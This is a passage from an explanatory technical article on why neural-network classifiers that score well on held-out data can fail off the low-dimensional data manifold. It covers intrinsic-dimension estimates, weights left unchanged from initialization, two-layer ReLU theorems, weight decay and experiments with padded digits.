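# Classifiers that are accurate on a low-dimensional data manifold and unreliable away from it

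## How little of the input space real data fill, and what a test score measures

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train a network by running labelled examples through it and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the outputs match the labels. The trained classifier can be right on more than 99% of new examples from the same source and still get other inputs wrong, often with no sign of a mistake. This is partly because real data take up a tiny and very thin part of the space of possible inputs, and the examples used to test the classifier come from the same part as those used to train it.

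### A curve in a room

MNIST, the standard beginner's data set, consists of grey 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each image is a list of 784 brightness values, so one can treat it as a point in a space with 784 coordinates. This space, called the *input space*, contains every possible setting of the pixels, and 784 is its *ambient dimension*. With 256 shades per pixel, there are about 10<sup>1888</sup> settings. Nearly all of them look like television static, but a digit classifier still returns a digit for each one.

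Nobody can picture 784 dimensions, so a bent wire in a three-dimensional room will serve as the example. The wire is a one-dimensional *manifold*, meaning a shape that may bend but looks flat from close enough. Its *intrinsic dimension* is 1 because one number, the distance along the wire from one end, fixes any position on it. The *ambient dimension* is that of the room, 3. At any point on the wire, one direction runs along it, the tangent direction, and two directions at right angles to that lead off the wire. These two are the *off-manifold directions*. The *dimension gap*, which mathematicians call the codimension, is the ambient dimension minus the intrinsic dimension, here 3 − 1 = 2.

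Suppose the wire has red beads along its left half and blue beads along its right. Training a classifier is like colouring every point in the room red or blue so that each bead sits at a point of its own colour. The beads determine the colours along the wire but constrain the corners of the room very little, so there are endless ways to colour those.

The *manifold hypothesis* is the claim that real high-dimensional data lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) repeat two arguments for it from a textbook by Ian Goodfellow and others. One is that small changes in brightness or contrast turn any photograph into another plausible photograph, so each image has neighbours that can be reached gradually. The other is that pixels drawn at random practically never form a picture, so plausible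 images must occupy a small region of the input space.

The success of learning also suggests that images have low intrinsic dimension. Sampling a function at just the corners of a cube in *d* dimensions takes 2<sup>*d*</sup> measurements, which is infeasible for *d* = 784. Yet networks learn to tell images apart from a few hundred or a few thousand examples per class. This is possible in theory if the images lie on a low-dimensional manifold, because the number of samples needed then grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension and does not depend on the ambient one. Pope and colleagues tested this with artificial pictures of two dog breeds, capping the intrinsic dimension at 16, 32, 64 or 128. The higher the cap, the more training pictures a network needed to reach the same test error.

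### Estimating the dimension from neighbouring points

With real images there is no wire to inspect, only the beads. The usual way to estimate the dimension goes back to a method that Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published in 2004, and it starts from counting. Draw a small ball around one data point and count the other points inside. If the data lie along a curve, doubling the radius roughly doubles the count. On a sheet the count goes up fourfold, in a solid eightfold. In general it grows as the radius to the power *d*, where *d* is the intrinsic dimension, and the ambient dimension does not enter. Levina and Bickel turned this around to get *d* from the distances between a point and its nearest neighbours. Write T<sub>j</sub> for the distance from a point to its *j*-th nearest neighbour, and choose a number *k* of neighbours to use. The estimate at that point is

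*d* ≈ 1 ÷ (the average of ln(T<sub>k</sub> / T<sub>j</sub>) over *j* = 1, …, *k* − 1).

With *k* = 2 only one ratio is left, and the method is called TwoNN. If the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the nearest one, the estimate is 1/ln 2, about 1.4. If it is only 5% farther away, the estimate is about 20. A smaller gap implies a higher dimension because in many dimensions most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so a point's neighbours lie at nearly the same distance. A single point gives a very noisy estimate, so researchers average the logarithms over the whole data set and then invert the average.

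*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) uses this estimator and reports about 13 for MNIST and 28 for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, each with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates. A cruder measure uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) counts how many of these directions are needed to account for 90% and 95% of the variance. The table lists these counts with the other estimates.

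| Method | MNIST (784 coordinates) | CIFAR-10 (3,072 coordinates) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distances, *k* = 5 | 13.36 | 27.66 | Haldar and colleagues |
| Neighbour distances, *k* = 5 | 11 | 21 | Pope and colleagues |
| TwoNN | 14.90 | 31.65 | Haldar and colleagues |
| TwoNN | 15 | 11 | Pope and colleagues |
| Local principal components | 38 | 9 | Haldar and colleagues |
| GeoMLE, a variant that corrects for curvature and uneven density | 25 | 96 | Pope and colleagues |
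| Path lengths through a graph of neighbours | 7 | 7 | Pope and colleagues |
| Principal components, 90% of variance | 86 | 98 | Melamed and colleagues |
| Principal components, 95% of variance | 153 | 216 | Melamed and colleagues |

Pope and colleagues estimate that ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has an intrinsic dimension between 26 and 43, although each image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 coordinates.

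These numbers disagree, but some of the disagreement is harmless because principal components count the linear directions needed to contain the data, which can exceed the data's own dimension. A wire coiled like a spring is one-dimensional but needs three such directions, and a curved sheet of images likewise needs many more than it has dimensions. Local principal component analysis tries to avoid this problem by working in small neighbourhoods, where a curve looks straight, but it then gives photographs of animals and vehicles a lower dimension than handwritten digits, which is hard to believe.

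The estimate also depends on *k*, the number of neighbours used. On MNIST, Pope and colleagues estimated a dimension of 7 with three neighbours and 13 with twenty. The two TwoNN estimates for CIFAR-10, 11 and 31.65, come from nominally the same method on the same data set, so the settings or samples must have differed.

A more serious problem is that the neighbour methods underestimate high dimensions when they have too little data. Pope and colleagues tested theirs on pictures from BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into an image. They held some entries at zero, so the pictures could not vary in more independent ways than the number of entries left free. With 10,000 pictures and *k* = 20, the estimates were 11.8 for 8 free entries, 27.9 for 32, 31.9 for 64 and 31.3 for 128. The estimate was slightly too high for 8 free entries, and the estimates levelled off near 32.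 The number of free entries is only an upper limit, so the pictures with 128 could conceivably have varied in fewer ways. But when the same team added random noise in 2,560 dimensions to CIFAR-10, which forces the true dimension to at least 2,560, the estimates were between 136 and 197.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, confirm that estimates of intrinsic dimension fall much further below the true dimension as the true dimension rises. They also dispute the common reply that an estimate is a lower bound and that comparisons between estimates are still meaningful. They prove that the layers of an ordinary network can only keep or reduce the dimension of the data passing through them, yet published estimates rise over the early layers, so the estimates must reflect something other than dimension. Their proof concerns data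 inside networks rather than raw images, but the same estimators are used for both.

It would be unwise, then, to rest much on the difference between 13 and 28. The dimension gap is another matter, since it survives very large errors. If the true figure for CIFAR-10 were ten times the neighbour-distance estimate, about nine in ten of the 3,072 directions would still lead off the manifold. For MNIST, even the 153 principal components leave 631 directions that share the last 5% of the variance. (Enlarging the same photographs adds coordinates and hardly changes the estimates, so the gap also depends on the choice of resolution.)

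### Doubts about the hypothesis

Pope and colleagues themselves call the manifold hypothesis controversial. Part of the controversy is whether the data lie on a single manifold. A handwritten 8 can vary in more ways than a 1, and smoothly turning a 2 into an 8 may require passing through shapes that are neither. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that images lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions.

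Brown and colleagues tested indirectly whether real images lie on separate pieces. Many image generators apply a continuous function to a connected cloud of random numbers, so their output is connected too. If real images lie on separate pieces, a single generator of this kind must produce some images that fall in the gaps. Brown and colleagues therefore compared one generator trained on all classes with a set of generators, one per class, trained with the same total computation. They scored the results by FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, where lower is better. Using one generator per class improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 51.2 to 36.8 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Splitting the images at random instead made both scores worse than with a single generator. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, splitting by class worsened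 the score from 145.0 to 209.9. They attribute this to the small number of images per class, and splitting the images with a clustering algorithm instead did improve the score, to 134.3. Their estimates of dimension for individual classes also varied widely in five of the six data sets they measured. They tested only images, and they allow that some classes, such as 1s and 7s, may touch. Whether the pieces are separate doesn't much affect the claim that real data fill little of the input space, because several low-dimensional pieces leave as much of it empty as one does.

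The manifold hypothesis is harder to defend for text. A language model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, its embedding. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) counted how many other tokens lie within a growing radius of each token. On a smooth manifold, a log-log plot of count against radius is a straight line whose slope is the dimension, so a significant kink in the line is evidence against a manifold. They found such kinks at 68 of the 50,257 tokens in GPT2, 33 of 32,016 in Llemma7B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral7B and 54 of 50,254 in Pythia6.9B.

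That is only about one token in a thousand, but a single failure would be enough to rule out a manifold that is smooth everywhere, and a token that passes the test isn't proof that the manifold is smooth there. Robinson and colleagues concede that a kink can also come from a manifold that bends more sharply than their test allows for. Their dimension estimates are at least as hard to reconcile with a low-dimensional manifold. For Llemma7B, the median is 4,096 at small radii, which is the full ambient dimension, and 11 at larger radii, so whether those embeddings count as low-dimensional seems to depend on the radius.

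In other cases the manifold idea does not clearly apply. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, point out that it assumes a continuous shape and a dense enough sample of points on it. Modular addition, in which one adds two whole numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a third number, has no underlying continuous shape, however many sums one collects. In other data sets a shape may exist, but there are too few examples to trace it. Walker and colleagues call such data sets *sparse* relative to a family of classifiers. Roughly, a data set is sparse if some classifiers in the family can treat each training point as its own template, with outputs that change near the point only along the direction of the point itself, and if the training loss on one point can change without affecting the loss on the others. By this definition,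 a larger network can make the same data set sparser, and adding altered copies of the training images makes it less sparse.

The manifold hypothesis is a decent approximation for images, a doubtful one for tokens, and meaningless for some discrete tasks. A weaker claim, which does not require a manifold, is that examples determine a classifier's outputs only where those examples lie.

### What a held-out score measures

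Engineers usually split their labelled data into three parts. They use the *training set* to fit the weights, the *validation set* to help choose between versions, such as a larger or smaller network or an earlier or later stopping point, and the *test set* only to measure the final model's accuracy. Accuracy on validation or test data is the *held-out score*, and the share of mistakes is the held-out error. The validation score tends to overstate the chosen version's accuracy, because the team chose that version for its score.

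Behind the held-out error stands a quantity that nobody can measure directly. Suppose some source, such as one hospital's scanner and its patients, produces inputs *x* with correct labels *y* according to a probability distribution D. The true error rate of a classifier *f* is

error(*f*) = the probability that *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*, when (*x*, *y*) comes from D.

A classifier's expected error is an average over the data distribution, with each input weighted by how often the source produces it. Inputs outside the *support*, the region where the source can produce data, therefore have no effect on the average. The share of mistakes on a test set estimates this average.

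A test score can be a very good estimate of accuracy on data from the same source as the test set. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on 10,000 test items. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.03%. A higher error rate would make a perfect score even less likely, so we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 0.03%. Real classifiers come close to a perfect score on some test sets. Pope and colleagues list 99.84% as the best accuracy on MNIST at the time, which is 16 mistakes in a test set of 10,000.

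The calculation assumes that the items are independent draws from D and that nobody used them to choose the classifier. It assumes nothing about the network, the number of pixels or the shape of the data, so people can rely on it widely. But the 0.03% applies to inputs drawn from D, and the calculation gives no bound for inputs from any other source.

Most classifiers also attach a number to each answer that looks like a probability. The network's last layer produces one score per class, z<sub>1</sub> to z<sub>C</sub>, and a formula called *softmax* converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

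confidence in class *c* = exp(z<sub>c</sub>) ÷ (exp(z<sub>1</sub>) + … + exp(z<sub>C</sub>)).

Softmax converts scores of 4, 1 and 0 into confidences of about 94%, 5% and 2%. Doubling the scores to 8, 2 and 0 raises the top confidence to 99.7%. *Softmax confidence* usually means this top figure. It depends only on the differences between scores. The formula has no "none of these" option, so a digit classifier must divide 100% among the ten digits even if the input is a photograph of a bicycle. It also doesn't measure how close an input is to the training data. A *silent failure* is a wrong answer with high confidence and no error message. It is hard to catch because users see only the answer and the confidence.

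### Three ways to be away from the data

A small change can move an input off the data manifold. Haldar and colleagues show an MNIST image of a 5 that their network classifies as a 3 after faint changes to the background pixels, though a person still sees a 5. They compare this with an attack along the manifold, which changes the image in ways that handwriting itself can vary. A person may hesitate over that image too. In their account, people would draw a boundary between the classes through the whole input space. The network's boundary follows the human one closely where there are data, but elsewhere it is only extrapolation. A small step off the manifold can therefore cross the network's boundary without going near the human one. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly, in whichever direction, so that a classifier gets it wrong.

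An input can also lie far from all the data, such as an image of pure static, a blank frame from a broken scanner, or a picture of a bicycle given to a digit classifier. Usually none of the available labels is correct for such an input, so any label the classifier picks will be wrong, and its confidence needs to be low enough to warn users.

An unseen combination of familiar properties is a different case, because such an input can look normal. If every 3 in a training set is in red ink and every 7 in blue, a blue 3 is still easy to read and in a familiar colour. But a rule based on ink colour fits the training examples as well as a rule based on shape, and the same would be true of test examples from the same source. Calling a blue 3 "off the manifold" stretches the term, because it is an ordinary handwritten digit that this particular source never produces.

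All three are forms of *distribution shift*, which is any difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on, and they can occur together. A hospital that replaces its scanner may get images with a faint new texture in every pixel. If it also moves the new machine to a different ward, it gets new pairings of machine and disease.

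## A network trained on data in a flat subspace

Pulled straight so that it passes through the origin of the room, the bent wire of the previous section becomes a *flat subspace*, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart through the origin. Real data don't lie exactly in a flat subspace, but for data that do, we can work out exactly how training affects a classifier away from the data and prove that testing on examples from the same source cannot detect this effect.

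### The weight that training never changes

A linear classifier has one weight per input coordinate. It multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds up the results:

score = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>d</sub>x<sub>d</sub>.

A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. Training starts from random weights and reduces the *loss*, a number that is large when the scores fit the labels badly. A common choice is the logistic loss, which for an example with label *y* (either +1 or −1) is ln(1 + exp(−*y* × score)). *Gradient descent* computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, a list called the gradient, and moves the weights a short way downhill. With the logistic loss, a training input *x* with label *y* changes the list of weights by

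(step size × *y* ÷ (1 + exp(*y* × score))) × *x*.

The expression in the outer brackets is a single number, so each example changes the weights only along the direction of its own input. After any number of steps, the weights equal the starting weights plus a sum of multiples of training inputs. If every training input lies in a flat subspace, that sum does too, so training doesn't change the part of the starting weights at right angles to the subspace.

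Suppose inputs have two coordinates and the data lies on the line x<sub>2</sub> = 0, where points with positive x<sub>1</sub> belong to the positive class and the others to the negative class. The random starting weights are (0, 3). The training point (2, 0) has label +1 and a score of 0, so with a step size of 1 the weights change by (2, 0) ÷ 2 = (1, 0), to (1, 3). No other point on the line can change the second weight either. If training ends at (2, 3), the 3 is left over from the start.

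The point (2, 0) scores 2 × 2 + 3 × 0 = +4, so it is classified correctly. Moving it to (2, −1.5) changes the score to 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, and the classifier labels it negative even though it is now farther from every negative example. The classifier's boundary, the line 2x<sub>1</sub> + 3x<sub>2</sub> = 0, crosses the data in the right place but at an angle of about 34 degrees instead of 90. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) summarises a similar account from Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin in 2016, in which boundaries tilt relative to the data manifold and so pass close to data points in directions where the data vary little.

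Calling the −0.5 a mistake assumes that the correct label depends only on the position along the line. In *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, He, Tsai and Ward (2022) make this assumption explicitly and point out that the usual training methods do not build it in. They study a version of the problem with squared-error loss, where every value of the leftover weight gives the same minimum loss and gradient descent leaves that weight at its initial value. The assumption is often reasonable for images. If a corner pixel is black in every training image of a digit, brightening it should not change the correct label from 5 to 3.

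The argument works for a subspace at any angle to the coordinate axes, because the axes can be rotated to fit it. It requires plain gradient descent, on all the data at once or on small random batches. Adam, a popular variant, scales the step for each coordinate separately, so its steps can leave a slanted subspace. Even with Adam, the data produce no gradient for the weight on a pixel that is always zero.

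### Why more validation data do not help

On the data, the leftover weight multiplies zero. The classifiers with weights (2, 3), (2, 0) and (2, −50) give the same score to every point on the line, so no training or held-out point can tell them apart. This is a case of a general result that holds for classifiers of any kind:

*If two classifiers f and g give the same answer everywhere on the support of a distribution D, they have the same expected held-out error on data from D, whatever they do elsewhere.*

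An input *x* drawn from D lies in the support with probability 1. On the support, *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*), so *f*(*x*) differs from the correct label *y* exactly when *g*(*x*) does. Therefore, *f* and *g* have the same probability of error.

The two classifiers also make the same mistakes on every held-out set, so their scores match exactly, not just on average. Ten million more validation examples from the same source would give a more precise estimate of their shared error rate but would not distinguish them. Nor would validation scores help an engineer choose among fifty trained versions that differ only off the support.

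If D occasionally produces inputs on which *f* and *g* disagree, their error rates can differ by at most the probability of such an input. If that probability is one in a million, a test set of 10,000 items has a 99% chance of containing no such input.

The result limits only tests that use inputs from D, and it does not imply that either classifier is wrong off the support. Anyone can find the 3 by reading the weights, or see its effect by trying an input with a non-zero x<sub>2</sub>.

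He and colleagues showed the same thing with a trained digit classifier that got 98.14% of MNIST test images right. They found the direction in the input space along which the MNIST images vary least. The variance along it is about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> times smaller than along the direction of greatest variation, so it is effectively zero. They then altered the network's first-layer weights along that direction by various amounts and fed it an image of a 2. None of these changes affected the output for "2" until they also moved the image in that direction.

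### Two-layer networks

A linear classifier is a very simple case, and one might hope that the problem goes away in a real neural network. Melamed and colleagues proved that it persists in networks with two layers. Their network has *d* inputs and *m* neurons. Neuron *i* has its own list of weights w<sub>i</sub> and computes a weighted sum of the inputs, w<sub>i</sub>·x. A function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one alone. Neurons with a positive sum are *active*. The output layer multiplies the result of each neuron by a number u<sub>i</sub> and adds them up:

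N(x) = u<sub>1</sub> max(0, w<sub>1</sub>·x) + … + u<sub>m</sub> max(0, w<sub>m</sub>·x).

The sign of N(x) gives the class. Each first-layer weight starts as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/*d*, a standard choice. Each u<sub>i</sub> is set at random to +1/√*m* or −1/√*m* and stays fixed. Gradient descent on the logistic loss trains only the first layer. The data lie in a flat subspace of dimension *d* − ℓ, so ℓ is the dimension gap.

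A training example changes w<sub>i</sub> by a multiple of its input *x* if neuron *i* is active, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The earlier argument therefore applies to each neuron, and every neuron keeps the off-manifold part of its starting weights. Mathematicians had already proved that networks with entirely random weights have adversarial examples, but training makes most weights far from random. The off-manifold part is still random, so Melamed and colleagues could apply the mathematics of random vectors to a trained network.

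Their Theorem 4.1 concerns the slope of the output with respect to the input, that is, how fast N changes as one moves the input. At any point of the data subspace, the slope in the steepest off-manifold direction is at least

√(*k*ℓ ÷ (2*md*)),

where *k* is the number of active neurons. This holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16) over the random starting weights. One can see where the formula comes from by adding up the frozen parts. The off-manifold slope is the sum of u<sub>i</sub> times the frozen part of w<sub>i</sub>, over the *k* active neurons. Each of the ℓ off-manifold coordinates of that sum is a random number with variance *k*/(*md*), so the length of the whole is typically about √(*k*ℓ/(*md*)). The theorem halves the quantity under the root to leave room for bad luck. It also relies on the fact that the frozen parts have no influence on which neurons are active at a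 data point, because there they multiply zero.

With 1,000 dimensions, 950 of them off-manifold, and half the neurons active, the bound is √(0.5 × 0.95 ÷ 2), or about 0.49. The typical value is about 0.69. If an input's score were 4 and the slope stayed at 0.49, a step of about 8 would bring the score to zero. By comparison, an input whose coordinates are all about 1 in size has a length of √1000, or about 32.

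The slope can change along the way, however, because neurons switch on and off. Theorem 5.1 handles this by constructing an adversarial step. The step adds the frozen parts of all neurons with a negative u<sub>i</sub> and subtracts the frozen parts of all neurons with a positive u<sub>i</sub>. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so a step in this direction raises the sum in every negative neuron and does not raise it in any positive neuron. The output falls, and a long enough step changes its sign. For inputs with a negative score, the step goes the opposite way.

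The direction does not depend on the input, so a single off-manifold direction flips every data point, and only the length of the step varies. It is at most

8√2 × |N(x)| × (*m* ÷ *k*′) × √(*d* ÷ ℓ),

where *k*′ counts the active neurons whose u<sub>i</sub> has the opposite sign to the current score.

The proof requires far more off-manifold dimensions than neurons, with ℓ at least 32(*m* − 1) ln(*m*<sup>2</sup>*d*). If 950 of 1,000 dimensions are off the manifold, the network can have at most four neurons. Even for an ImageNet picture, with 150,528 coordinates, the limit is only about 200. Melamed and colleagues call this a technical limitation of their method. The bound on the step is also loose. If *k*′ is a quarter of the neurons, the bound in the 1,000-dimensional example is about 46 times the score, so even a score of 1 allows a step longer than the input.

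They argue that the step is small compared with the input's length of √*d* when *d* is very large. Training practically stops once the scores of the hardest training points reach about (ln *d*)<sup>2</sup>, which grows much more slowly than √*d*. But for *d* = 1,000, (ln *d*)<sup>2</sup> is about 48 and √*d* is about 32, so the argument doesn't guarantee a small step at that size. The theorem explains how one direction can work for all inputs, but the evidence that this happens in networks of practical size comes from experiments.

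### Seven points on a line, and digits in 32 dimensions

The smallest experiment used seven training points, equally spaced on the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). Melamed and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 neurons on them, this time training both layers from the PyTorch library's default starting weights. They stopped when every point had a score of at least 0.3 in the direction of its correct class. The boundary separated the points correctly along the diagonal but ran close beside them, so a small step off the diagonal was enough to change the class. A five-layer network trained on the same points had the same fault, and so did a two-layer network trained on 25 points in a plane inside three-dimensional space. None of these networks meets the condition of Theorem 5.1, which suggests that the condition is needed more for the proof than for the effect to occur.

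They also measured distances to the boundary in higher dimensions, using three-layer networks and two data sets. One consisted of random points on a 28-dimensional sphere inside a 784-dimensional space. The other was MNIST with each image reduced to its 32 main principal components. For 200 random points, they searched for the shortest step that changed the class, first within the data subspace, then at right angles to it, and then without restriction. They repeated this for several networks whose initial first-layer weights they had divided by increasingly large factors.

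Smaller starting weights lengthened the off-manifold steps, as the theory predicts. They also lengthened the unrestricted steps, but barely changed the steps within the data subspace. This is good evidence that weights left over from initialization cause the off-manifold weakness, because a change that made the network more robust in general should have lengthened the steps in every direction.

### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

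The most direct remedy is to use smaller starting weights. If they have standard deviation β, the off-manifold slope is at most β√(2*k*ℓ/*m*) with the same high probability. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the standard β of about 0.032 gives an upper bound of 0.97. Melamed and colleagues propose β = 1/(*d*√2), which is about 0.0007 here and lowers the bound to 0.022. By the same rough estimate as before, reducing a score of 4 to zero would then take a step of more than 180, several times the length of the input.

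Small starting weights can slow training, though. For deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLU, He and colleagues found a minimum time that training needs to change the combined weights appreciably. If the combined weights of *L* layers start at a small size ε, this minimum is proportional to ε<sup>2/*L* − 1</sup>. With ten layers, a start ten times smaller makes it about six times longer.

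*Weight decay*, also known as L<sub>2</sub> regularisation, removes the leftover during training. The engineer adds a penalty to the loss, half of a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights, and as a result every step also subtracts a small fraction of each weight. The data keep rebuilding the weights they need. No data point rebuilds the leftover, which shrinks at each step by the factor

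1 − (step size × λ).

With a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the factor is 0.99995. After 50,000 steps, about 8% of the leftover remains (0.99995<sup>50,000</sup> ≈ 0.08). In the two-coordinate example, the 3 becomes about 0.25. If the other weight is still about 2, the point (2, −1.5) scores 4 − 0.37 = 3.63, which is correct. After only 5,000 steps, 78% of the leftover would remain, so weak decay removes little of it in a short training run.

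In the seven-point experiment, either dividing the default starting weights by 3 or adding a penalty with a constant of 0.005 was enough to push the boundary well away from the data. The validation score does not show a need for either remedy, because the classifier is equally accurate on the data with a leftover of 3 or 0.25.

Both remedies also amount to a guess about the labels off the manifold, because a classifier with no leftover ignores every direction in which the training data did not vary. Ignoring those directions is right for a stray bright pixel in the corner of a digit image, but it would be wrong for a scan that shows a tumour in a region that was black in every training scan.

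### Whether longer training solves the problem

Haldar and colleagues object that leftover weights matter only because training stops early. Once a network classifies all its training data correctly, increasing the useful weights always lowers the logistic loss further, so in theory they grow without limit. The leftover weights stay the same size, so their share of the total shrinks toward zero. In the limit, each neuron's weights point in the direction of a weighted sum of training inputs, which has no off-manifold part. Haldar and colleagues conclude that leftover weights are not the main cause of off-manifold adversarial examples, but they concede that the starting weights remain a factor because real training is finite.

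The two-coordinate example shows roughly how long this takes. Suppose the training data are just (2, 0) and (−2, 0), one in each class, and the first weight starts at 0. The point (2, 0) must move a distance of 2w<sub>1</sub>/3 off the line for its classification to flip. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight grows roughly as follows.

| Steps of gradient descent | First weight | Leftover weight | Off-manifold step that flips (2, 0) |
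|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 2 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 55,000 | 5 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 1.2 billion | 10 | 3 | 6.7 |

The objection is correct in the limit, but the useful weight grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Weight decay removes most of the leftover weight within 50,000 steps, while training alone takes more than a billion steps to double the useful weight from 5 to 10.

Haldar and colleagues also tried both remedies in simulations and found that they helped only slightly. But their simulated data do not lie in one flat subspace. Each cluster of points has its own random shift, partly in off-manifold directions, and a network can use these shifts to recognise the cluster. When it does, its off-manifold weights are learned, and neither remedy is designed to remove learned weights. The simulations do not contradict the results for flat data, but they show that leftover weights are not the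 only source of off-manifold weakness. The dimension gap has a separate effect, which the next section covers.

Real data differ from both models because they usually vary a little in almost every direction. If the standard deviation off the subspace is σ, training can change every weight, but He and colleagues show that for linear networks the time to learn the off-manifold weights grows as 1/σ<sup>2</sup>. These weights can still be too large when training is complete. With *N* training examples, the best-fitting off-manifold weight can be as large as a constant times 1/(σ√*N*), because the classifier fits accidental patterns in the small variations. If σ is 0.01, this bound equals the constant at 10,000 examples, and reducing it to a tenth of that takes a million. Adding noise to the training inputs raises σ, which speeds up learning and lowers the bound, but it also reduces accuracy on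 clean data to some extent.

*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rate for low-variance directions. Gradient descent has to use steps small enough for the directions in which the data vary most, and these are far too small for the others. If the data vary 100 times as much along the manifold as off it, the off-manifold weights need about 10,000 times as many steps. This matters when the classes overlap along the manifold. In the paper's example, wing length separates most birds from most insects, and a beak distinguishes a hummingbird from a large insect. A classifier quickly reaches a low loss by using wing length, but takes much longer to learn to use the beak. The proofs cover linear classifiers and two-layer linear networks.

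They then trained image classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, which is far longer than usual. They used no weight decay or special defence. The training loss was close to zero after about 10 epochs, and test accuracy stayed at about 100% on MNIST and 95% on Fashion-MNIST for most of the run. During training, they attacked the networks by changing every pixel by up to a fixed limit in whichever direction raised the loss. Accuracy under attack kept rising. With an optimiser that adapts its steps to the curvature of the loss, it reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST at a limit of 0.3, where black is 0 and white is 1. They cite an earlier figure of 3.5% for an ordinarily trained MNIST network under an attack of the same strength.

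If these gains are real, they support the reply to the objection, since an engineer who stopped at 10 epochs would have had the same test score and a much more fragile network. But the CIFAR-10 result gives reason for doubt, because 4,000 epochs of ordinary training gave about 60% accuracy under attack, more than the 47% cited for a network trained specifically to resist such attacks. The attack follows the slope of the loss, which almost vanishes when the loss is almost zero, so some of the improvement could come from a weaker attack and not from a stronger network. Networks with batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales the signals inside a network, showed no improvement.

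### Deeper networks and curved manifolds

In a deeper ReLU network, the first layer still receives the raw input, so its off-manifold weights still do not change. He and colleagues prove this for any number of layers, provided that the data lie exactly in a flat subspace and the first layer connects every input to every neuron. The later layers do change, however, and they multiply the first layer's output. He and colleagues could follow the combined effect in deep linear networks, where training can reduce or increase the unchanged weights' influence on the output, depending on the starting weights. When the useful weights have to grow from small starting values, this influence grows too, though no faster than the useful weights do. In this case, depth makes the classifier less reliable off the manifold than a linear classifier with the same start.

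Curvature is a bigger obstacle. If the training points lie around a circle centred on the origin of a plane, their inputs point in every direction of the plane, so gradient descent can change every part of the weights, even though the circle is one-dimensional and the dimension gap is 1. In general, only the part of the weights at right angles to the smallest flat subspace containing all the training inputs stays frozen. For MNIST, that part corresponds to pixels that are black in every training image and other combinations of pixels that never vary, not to all the directions left after subtracting an intrinsic dimension of 13 from 784. In most of the 631 directions that share the last 5% of MNIST's variance, the weights change slowly, so the convergence rates above apply and the exact result does not.

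Melamed and colleagues leave as an open problem when a network trained on data from a curved manifold has a small adversarial step perpendicular to the manifold. There appears to be no proof for trained networks from 2025 or 2026. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers a more realistic type of image network, but with random weights.

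*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* points out that the gap between the manifold and the input space cannot explain all adversarial examples, because David Stutz and colleagues found in 2019 that some also lie on the manifold. When the manifold is a flat subspace, the leftover weights multiply zero at every point on it, so those examples must have another cause.

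## Padded digits and enlarged photographs: more unused directions at the same accuracy

Haldar and colleagues argue that a larger dimension gap makes a classifier more fragile even when training has removed all effect of the starting weights. A direct test is to add coordinates to a set of images without adding information, train a new classifier on these images, and check whether smaller changes than before cause mistakes.

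### Grey borders and three sizes of photograph

The first test adds a grey border *P* pixels wide around every MNIST digit, with a brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A padded image has (28 + 2*P*)<sup>2</sup> coordinates, so a 3-pixel border raises the number from 784 to 1,156. (The paper gives the increase as 4*P*<sup>2</sup> + 2*P*, which is 42 for this border instead of 372 and doesn't match its own example.) The border is the same on every image, so the distances between digits and the intrinsic dimension don't change, and every added direction is off-manifold.

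The classifier was a small convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. It had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a layer of 100 neurons and one output per digit. Haldar and colleagues trained it for 10 epochs at each border width and repeated everything 30 times. In a second version, they stopped training when the loss reached 0.02 instead of after 10 epochs. The loss on an image is −ln(confidence in the correct class). When the classifier is wrong, that confidence is at most 50%, so the loss on that image is at least 0.69. A loss of 0.02 therefore means that at most 0.02 ÷ 0.69, or about 3%, of the training images are misclassified, whatever the border width.

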